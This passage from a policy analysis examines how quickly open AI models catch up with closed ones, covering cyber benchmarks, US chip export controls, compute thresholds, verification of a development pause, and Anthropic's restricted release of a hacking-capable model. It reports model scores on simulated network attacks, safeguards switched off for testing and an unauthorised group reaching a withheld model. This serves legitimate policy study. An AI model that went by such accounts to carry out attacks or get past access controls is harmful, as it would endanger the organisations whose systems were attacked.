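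AISI gives a range because it used two kinds of cyber test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as closed models released four months earlier. The second was a set of simulated attacks on whole computer networks. The best known of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in the simulated attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and because a model may stall when it can't sustain a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill.

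Another group, Lyptus Research, used 291 tasks and found that open models were about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The cyber estimates agree fairly well, given how different the researchers' methods were.

### One model, several lags

The general estimates agree less well, and Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of test matters:

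| Test | Kimi K3's position at release |
|---|---|
| Four tests of agents, by Cloutier and colleagues | Ahead of Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old |
| Artificial Analysis index, calculated by scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| The index Raschka uses | 95 days behind |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, calculated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Still below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old |

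The first two measures mostly test the work that agents do for paying customers. Coding problems and agent tasks make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, so it is a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness. However, a model can score well on it without being strong at mathematics or hacking.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 weaker at hacking than the most capable American models. The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The top American models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none. In a 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It did finish the attack in one of ten attempts, so it had some of the frontier models' ability but was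 less reliable.

Developers can also make a lag look shorter by choosing which test results to publish. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old. CAISI chose its own set of benchmarks before seeing any results, and found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The differences were small on well-known public tests such as GPQA Diamond, where V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. They were larger on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, where V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

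CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek when it repeated the GPQA test, so DeepSeek had not simply exaggerated its scores. An analysis by SPAR, a student research programme, found that developers' own scores are on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. If both sides inflate their scores equally, the comparison between them changes little. The choice of tests, and training aimed at those tests, seem to affect it more.

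Developers can easily train for public tests by building practice problems that closely resemble them, and may accidentally include the questions in their training text. A spring 2026 comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks suggests how much this matters. For a series of scores on each benchmark, it measured how long after the first closed model passed that score the first open model did. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test that few developers are likely to have trained for, in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

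Some errors make followers look worse than they are. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep test questions secret, and faults in those companies' software sometimes lower the scores. OpenAI has had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, which could raise its models' scores on that test. AISI thinks its own results slightly underestimate open models, because it did not tune its methods to maximize their performance.

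Even so, the private tests are probably the better guide to new kinds of work. An open model may be only a month or two behind on routine code, but the lag on unfamiliar problems is likely closer to eight months.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these estimates start from a model's release, but its developer has it earlier. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if training ended in mid-February, 114 days passed before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the related model available to the public.

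Followers also delay releasing their models, so release dates misstate the true lag only by the difference between the two delays. If the leader keeps a model private for four months and the follower for one, release dates understate the lag by three months. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by American companies could account for about one month of the difference in delays. The error could be much larger if a leader never releases its best model, because outsiders would then compare the follower with a weaker one.

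### Gaps that open with each new method

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different tests for each, because as tests become too easy, they stop distinguishing the best models. In each era, one company found a new approach and moved ahead, and then others worked out what it had done.

According to one analysis, open models take half as long in each era as in the one before to match the closed model that began it. Meta took roughly 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo with Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek matched o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Moonshot matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. This pattern rests on only three cases, and the third depends on which model is taken to have begun the era. GPT-5.2 was released within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher, and no open model passed it for six months. If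 the era began with GPT-5.2, the third wait was about 70 percent of the second rather than half.

The other evidence does not show such a rapid decline. On Epoch AI's general index the average lag has barely changed, and on the 17 benchmarks it was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. These findings can all be true, because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long followers take to match the first model of an era, while the others measure how far followers are behind the latest model. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. By the time Moonshot matched Opus 4.5, several newer frontier models were out.

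The most recent example of a gap opening is in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. AISI measured the lag in July and warned that open models might not repeat such a jump at the same pace. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three of AISI's new network tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the lag has "broadly held", so at least in this case, followers did not take much longer to copy a larger jump.

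### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

In Gan's scenario, the gap in capability grew while the lag in months stayed almost steady. A constant lag would also produce a growing gap on Epoch AI's index, because the frontier has sped up. Before April 2024 it rose by about eight points a year, so a follower four months behind would have trailed by about 2.7 points. At the later rate of 15 points a year, the same follower would trail by 5 points.

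In hacking, the capability gap between leaders and followers may have grown even as the time lag shrank. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months, and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. If a follower is *m* months behind and the doubling time is *d* months, the leader can complete tasks 2^(*m*/*d*) times as long, so the gap grows if *d* falls by a larger proportion than *m*.

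| | Lag (middle of AISI's range) | Doubling time | Leader's task length compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 months | 8 months | 2.0 times |
| Mid-2026 | 5.5 months | 4.7 months | 2.2 times |

The lag fell by almost a third, but the leader's advantage in task length grew slightly. This calculation is rough because AISI gives the lags as wide ranges and its doubling times come from a separate analysis. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend, so the leaders' advantage in spring 2026 was probably larger than calculated.

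A hospital that wants to fix its computers before criminals can use Mythos-level hacking tools needs to know the lag, meaning how long followers take to match the leader. For anyone competing with the owner of the best model, the gap in capability matters more. The lag can shrink while the gap grows, so containment can get harder even as the leader's position at the frontier gets stronger.

### Frontier performance on one graphics card

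The best open models are too large for an ordinary computer, so most people who use them still depend on a data centre. Epoch AI therefore also measured how long it takes for models that fit on a single gaming graphics card to match the performance of frontier models. In August 2025 it put the lag at six to 12 months for Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, according to a copy of its text on Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

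Scores from 2026 suggest a lag near the top of that range. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, which fits on such a card if its owner compresses the weights. It came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 points in Epoch AI's May data. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3, so the small model was at least ten months behind. Its score is uncertain by several points in either direction, and compressing the weights can reduce accuracy.

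The private tests imply that a small model would be further behind on unfamiliar work. Its owner would also have far less computing power than a data centre. But the owner would not need an account with a developer or hosting company, so neither could monitor the model or switch it off.

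## Limits on chips and large training runs as costs fall

A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a small town, so it is easier to track than gaming cards, which are too numerous to monitor individually. Governments that want to slow the spread of AI have mostly restricted chips, because inspectors can count them and very few companies can make them. Nvidia, for example, designs the H200 processor but relies on one company, TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture it. Training methods are harder to restrict because they can pass between companies in a paper or in an employee's head, with no shipment for customs to inspect.

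An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that speed. On those assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 H200s for three months. A developer would find it hard to buy, house and power that many chips in secret.

### What the United States restricts

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since 7 October 2022. The controls covered both advanced chips and the equipment for making chips, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), an update from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them. The original rule restricted fast processors that also had fast links to one another. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which had slower links, until the Bureau closed that gap in October 2023.

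The United States has since both tightened and loosened its rules. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made it easier to sell chips such as the H200 to China by reviewing export license applications case by case instead of presuming it would deny them.

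That easier policy covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 15,800, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips score well above the limit.

A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restricts renting chips to Chinese companies, adds five countries from which chips might reach China, and repeals most of the 2025 framework, including the control on weights.

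| Export | American rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blackwell chips to China | Needs a licence, which the agency presumes it will refuse |
| H200-class chips to China | Needs a licence, which the agency considers case by case |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Needs a licence, with an exception for American-headquartered users |
| Advanced chips for a data centre that rents significant compute to Chinese companies | Needs a licence anywhere in the world |
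| Model weights | No specific control |

Congress may tighten these rules again. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of an annual defence bill on 8 December. The bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months. The bill had not yet become law.

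### What has happened to China's supply

*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described July deliveries of H200s to China as negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received some in August, but most of each company's allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

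Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and stopped shipping them without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

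At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H200s would take nine and a half months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. The chips in Hong Kong could do it in about five days if they all worked together efficiently. Beijing is giving up a great deal of computing power to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology, so those companies' current shortage of computing power is a poor measure of what American controls achieve.

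There is better evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers in earlier years. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The tenfold gap in spending on compute between Anthropic and both MiniMax and Zhipu is harder to interpret, because those two Chinese companies also have much less money.

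Results also depend on the officials who apply the rules. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the official overseeing the export-control agency, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### How computing power gets through

Smugglers can buy chips through a company in a country that is allowed to import them, then ship them to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are asking whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore into diverted chips. The defence bill would require businesses to track their chips.

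One way to check a chip's location is to time how long it takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within a ten-millisecond round trip is probably no more than 1,000 kilometres away, about half the distance to mainland China.

The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers were negotiating as part of the defence bill, would let the Commerce Department choose between such location checks and other methods, including periodic audits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), whose author has no legal background, examines a version that a House committee passed in March. It objects that a company could move smuggled chips before a scheduled audit, and that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The objection about moving chips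 seems right for audits. Location checks could be much more frequent, but they would not reveal who was using a chip.

That matters because a Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia and use them from Shenzhen without moving them across a border. The November rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to get a licence. The limit also applies to several data centres that work together as one. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

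The limit equals about 760 H200s. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take that many chips more than ten years, but they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months.

China can also make its own chips. James reports that Chinese chips have been taking over the domestic market, which helps explain why Beijing can hold back imports. The United States therefore faces a difficult trade-off, because refusing to sell chips gives Chinese manufacturers customers who might have preferred Nvidia. Limits on chipmaking equipment make it harder for those manufacturers to meet their customers' needs. The defence bill would push American allies to restrict more of that equipment, although McGuire says it is weaker than the original proposal.

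### Why a fixed threshold loses its hold

Governments can also regulate training runs. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which developers face stricter duties.

A threshold of this kind is simple, but the capability it covers changes every year. At the central estimate of a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, a model that took 10²⁶ operations takes a thirty-sixth as many two years later, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴:

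| Years later | Operations needed, sixfold gain a year | H200s needed for a three-month run | H200s needed if the gain is only threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 10,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 25 | 400 |

A regulator could lower the threshold sixfold each year to keep covering the same capability, but it would soon be supervising universities and small companies. After four years it would have to look for groups of 25 chips. Even with the slower gain, the number of chips needed falls eightyfold in that time.

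Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A regulator that kept its threshold at 10²⁶ to cover only the most advanced models, expecting leading developers to exceed it, would therefore have missed some of the models it meant to cover, as well as the followers that later matched them.

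The size of a training run also doesn't account for what a distilled model gained from its teacher's compute, or what any model gains from reasoning longer. A law could count the teacher's compute too, but a regulator would then have to find out where the training data came from.

### Progress on frozen hardware

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) examines how much language models could still improve through better algorithms if governments froze the computing power available to developers.

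 They distinguished methods that help at every scale from methods whose main benefits appear only with a lot of compute.

The researchers trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, a twelfth of what full training would take. They changed one technique at a time and counted the steps each new version needed to reach the standard model's final loss. If it took half as many steps, the "compute-equivalent gain" was 2. A gain below 1 meant the technique made training less efficient.

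| Technique | What it does | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps values inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode how far apart words are | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Makes better use of a chip's memory | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model runs | 0.67 | 0.93 |
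| Sparse attention | Lets each word draw on only some earlier words | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The often-quoted gain of 3.5 comes from the smaller model. The gain was 1.8 on the larger one, so even techniques that are supposed to help at every scale helped less at the larger size. Two sizes are too few to tell whether the gain would keep shrinking. FlashAttention also cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 with almost no change in the number of steps, so the same chips could do more training in a day.

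The last two techniques did harm at the smaller size and almost none at the larger. That fits the idea that they need scale, but neither helped in these tests. Sanderson and colleagues drew their evidence of large benefits from published results. The Transformer, for instance, matched or beat earlier translation programs with 20 to 50 times less compute.

These models had about a six-thousandth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3. The experiments measured only pretraining loss, so they cannot show whether the gains carry over to useful abilities or to reinforcement learning. The researchers also did not test a mixture-of-experts design. The three helpful techniques appeared between 2016 and 2022. If they were the only advances of that kind, efficiency would have risen by about 23 percent a year on the smaller model, far below sixfold. The true figure must be higher, because the three techniques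 are only a sample.

One of the researchers, Josephson, views chip controls more favourably than the paper's headline result might suggest. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) guesses that methods dependent on large-scale compute account for perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain. Developers with few chips would struggle to discover these methods because they look useless or harmful in small tests. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use hundreds of advanced chips, more than most outsiders have.

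DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of progress under export controls. Its final training run took 2.79 million H800 chip-hours, not counting DeepSeek's experiments. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on the better H100 and performed about as well or worse. The elevenfold difference overstates what DeepSeek's algorithms contributed, because the two companies also used different data and Meta's model was unusually inefficient.

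V3 shows that controls did not stop a Chinese developer from getting close to the frontier, but not that a developer can do so with very few chips. DeepSeek's training run used the equivalent of about 1,300 chips working for three months, and Nvidia had designed those chips to comply with the 2022 rule. Josephson adds that the most important of DeepSeek's methods work best at large scale.

### Verifying a pause while compute grows

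If two countries agreed to stop developing more capable AI, each would want to know that the other had stopped. In Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause development from 2035 to 2040. Each country declares its compute. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited places.

Gan studies how long such an agreement could last if both countries keep adding chips for customers and safety research. In his main example, compute doubles every six months. The capability gap between the countries stays fixed, but the later a follower starts a secret programme, the more chips it can use and the less time it needs to reach the leader's frozen level. The leader then has less time to find out and respond.

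Gan gives each outcome a value to each country: 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 1.0 for an open race, and 3.2 for a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer in time. Discovery leads back to the race. If *p* is the chance of discovery in time, cheating doesn't pay when:

1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5

This requires *p* to be at least 32 percent. As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of discovery, which costs more. Both countries prefer the agreement to a race only while the agreement's value, minus the cost of inspection, is above 1.0.

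| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Longest average time inspectors can take to find it | Value of the agreement after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months | 0.70 |

In this example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If inspection costs half as much, it lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the countries never sign. If both sides also promise to do the same safety research, and inspectors verify that they do, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, it lasts only until month 10.9. Plan A's pause would have to last 60 months.

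Gan chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates are not forecasts. The result also assumes that briefly overtaking a paused rival is decisive. In his main scenario, a leader that restarted after a 36-month pause would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

The mechanism is convincing, and it suggests that an agreement should limit the growth of compute as well as its use. In Gan's equations, the time available to respond would stop shrinking if the follower's research capacity stopped growing. But inspectors who only counted chips could miss part of the danger, because better algorithms would make the same chips more useful to a secret programme.

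### What chip limits do after a technique has spread

A follower that obtains the leader's best model but has a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies at the same speed. This may not matter to a single hospital or criminal group, but it would matter a great deal to a country that wanted AI to do much of its scientific research or defend all its networks.

Fewer chips also mean fewer experiments. In Tadepalli's model, a developer with a tenth of the leader's research compute and an equal research workforce progresses at about 35 percent of the leader's pace. If AI systems running on those same chips replaced the researchers at both, the developer's research labour would also be a tenth of the leader's, and its pace would drop to a tenth. Controls on chips could therefore preserve a lead more effectively as research becomes automated.

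If costs fall at the rates estimated earlier, controls that limit a follower to a third of the compute it would otherwise have delay it by about six months. If the controls also slow the growth of its compute, the delay grows with each new capability.

Gan's model also suggests that chip limits work better alongside measures against copying. In the model, a follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9. Gan does not compare the costs of the two policies, and a government may find it much easier to block chip shipments than to stop ideas from spreading.

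Export controls on China do little to keep a dangerous AI capability from small groups elsewhere. A group in a country that can import chips freely may need to run only a few copies of a model, and it can download the weights from a Chinese or American developer. Controls based on counting chips work best against a rival that needs hundreds of thousands of them.

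## Withholding a model and what the delay buys

A developer can temporarily stop small groups from downloading a powerful model by keeping it private or giving it only to selected users. Other developers keep working in the meantime, so the value of the delay depends on what defenders do before someone else releases a similar model. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave defenders about seven months.

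### Who got access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, explains why the company did not offer Mythos Preview to the public. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic still lacked the safeguards it needed to sell the model widely, and it expected other developers to reach this level soon.

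Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so they could repair that software first. Eleven joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source software groups.

On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The project's 200 or so partners were at most one in a thousand of those, though many of the others use the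 partners' software.

A week later, Anthropic released a separate model, Claude Mythos 5. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that at first only organisations that already had Mythos Preview could use it, while the public got a related model, Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) adds that Fable 5 has safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions, some of which Anthropic lifted for Mythos 5. As recently as 2 June, Anthropic had written that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

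Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI. In one set of simulated operations, it succeeded 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could use.

The restrictions did not work entirely as planned. The technology site VKTR reported that an unauthorised group got into Anthropic's most dangerous model within days of its launch. The American government also used its export-control powers to order a halt to all use of the two June models, according to a notice from Anthropic. By October, however, Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for one of three levels of access.

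### What defenders did with the time

Defenders found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported more than 10,000 serious flaws found in about six weeks. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262 percent more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models did a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks.

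Some of this increase may have come from spending more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if run as widely. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's clearest advantages in this work were raising fewer false alarms and being better at identifying which flaws mattered, so people spent less time checking its reports.

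Repairs came much more slowly. By late May, Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects had found 6,202 apparently serious flaws, and developers had patched 97 flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities*. The gap had widened six months later, when VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings of all kinds in Anthropic's public record. Anthropic had marked 217 of them, or 0.6 percent, as fixed. Since September, the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

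The count by VulnCheck, which sells security information, leaves a lot out. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public record covers only open-source software, so it misses flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products. VulnCheck also found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the standard public catalogue of flaws, twice the number marked as fixed. Developers usually publish such entries together with a repair, so the record may be missing some open-source repairs too.

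Even so, volunteers who maintain free software could not keep up, and many reports wasted their time. Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419, and curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received.

A patch protects only the people who install it. A hospital that waits months to update its computers may be worse off in the meantime, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is.

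### When an open model caught up

In a comparison that AISI published on 8 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro became the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the scores:

| Test network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with standard protections; the model starts inside | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; reached step 20 of 23 on average | Finished 2 of 10; reached step 19 on average |
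| Better-protected version; the model starts outside | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none; its best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Well-secured network with no known weaknesses | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

These differences are too small to show that Kimi is better. If two models each had a 25 percent chance of finishing, their totals after ten attempts each would differ about four times out of five. The networks had no staff or software responding to the attack, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to break into.

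Each successful attempt by Kimi cost about $42. If failures cost the same, an attacker would spend roughly $420 for one success on the better-protected network. AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, but the ordinary version of Kimi carried out every task.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and Moonshot published its weights in November. But defenders had been using Mythos Preview since April, and the two Mythos models were similar at hacking. The restriction therefore gave the partners about seven months before anyone could download a comparable model.

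The head start may have been longer for some skills. Mythos Preview's largest advance was in turning known flaws into working attacks, a skill these tests did not measure separately. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot deliberately weakened this skill in its model before publishing the weights. This precaution is unusual, but someone with the weights might restore the skill through further training.

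By then, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest test network (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones during 2027, according to Faisal. Defenders who have just dealt with the flaws that Mythos Preview could find may therefore have to start again on those that a more capable model can find.

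### Whom a restriction delays

Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable one. Commey (2026) builds a mathematical model on this observation in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A state hacking agency could steal the weights, distil a model it can access, or use a foreign one. A small water company probably couldn't do any of this, so a restriction meant for the agency might delay the water company more.

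In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate. A group with a rate of 0.5 a year waits two years on average, and one with a rate of 2 waits six months. Between sophisticated adversaries and defenders, the group with the higher rate gains an advantage in access from the restriction.

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The chance that a group has found a substitute after one year is 1 − e^(−rate). Immediate release would raise that chance to 100 percent for everybody:

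| | Chance of access after a year of restriction | Added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers with no other route | 0% | 100 points |

Release therefore gives defenders more new access than it gives sophisticated adversaries. But it gives the most to opportunistic attackers, who could not build or steal a model but would misuse one if they could get it easily, and there may be a great many of them. So the condition on the two rates does not by itself favour release.

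Access also matters less than what people can do with it. Suppose adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, at rates of 2 and 0.5, but each adversary gets five times as much use from the model as each defender. After one year, release adds 5 × e^(−2), or 0.68 units of capability, for the adversaries and e^(−0.5), or 0.61, for the defenders. Publishing the weights is also irreversible, while a company that holds a model back can still release it later.

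Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards did best in 43.6 percent of them. Giving defenders the model first and everyone else later did best in 31.3 percent, permanent restriction in 18.3 percent, and open release with few safeguards in 6.8 percent. These shares depend on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities. The share for permanent restriction varied between 7.7 and 32.3 percent as Commey widened that range.

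Nobody has measured the rates themselves. AISI's lag measures how long an open model takes to match a closed one, but a spy agency may have an equivalent model sooner, and a hospital may need another year to make any use of the open one.

A company's interests can also bias its decision about whether to withhold a model. Anthropic planned to charge its partners for Mythos Preview once their free use ran out, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Restricting access protects such income whether or not it makes anyone safer. Open release can also serve a company's interests if it undercuts a competitor's product while misuse harms other people.

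### The chance of finishing in time

When selected defenders get a model first, they benefit fully only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Commey calculates the chance of this. Let m be the rate at which a defender completes its protections, s the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and T the number of years before public release:

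chance of finishing in time = m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)T))

The fraction m / (m + s) is the chance that the defender finishes before the adversary. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the public release.

Suppose a defender takes six months on average, so m = 2, and public release comes after half a year. If s = 0.95, the fraction is 2 / 2.95, or 0.68, and the other factor is 1 − e^(−1.475), or 0.77. Multiplying them gives the defender about a 52 percent chance of finishing in time. If adversaries are faster and s = 2, the chance falls to 43 percent.

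| Defender's average time | Public release after | Chance if s = 0.95 | Chance if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Six months | 52% | 43% |
| Six months | One year | 64% | 49% |
| Three months | Six months | 74% | 63% |
| Two years | Six months | 18% | 14% |

Doubling the defender's speed helps more here than doubling the length of the restriction. When adversaries are fast, a longer restriction adds very little because they will probably have found a substitute already. Paying people to check and install repairs could therefore help more than another six months of secrecy.

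The assumption of a constant rate fits theft better than open-weight release, because a thief might succeed on any day, while a release reaches everyone at once. If no adversary could get a substitute until an open model appeared after seven months, a defender with m = 2 would have a 69 percent chance of finishing first. Almost a third of such defenders would still be exposed, and an attacker may need only one of them.

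### Preventing the spread altogether

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose non-proliferation, in which governments would keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as they restrict the materials for nuclear weapons. Governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and make sure AI services have strong safeguards.

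Helen Toner (2025) replies in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that falling costs let more and more people reach any given capability. To keep holding it back, a government would have to watch ever more people and computers. This objection fits the earlier estimate that a training run needing 32,000 chips today might need only 25 in four years.

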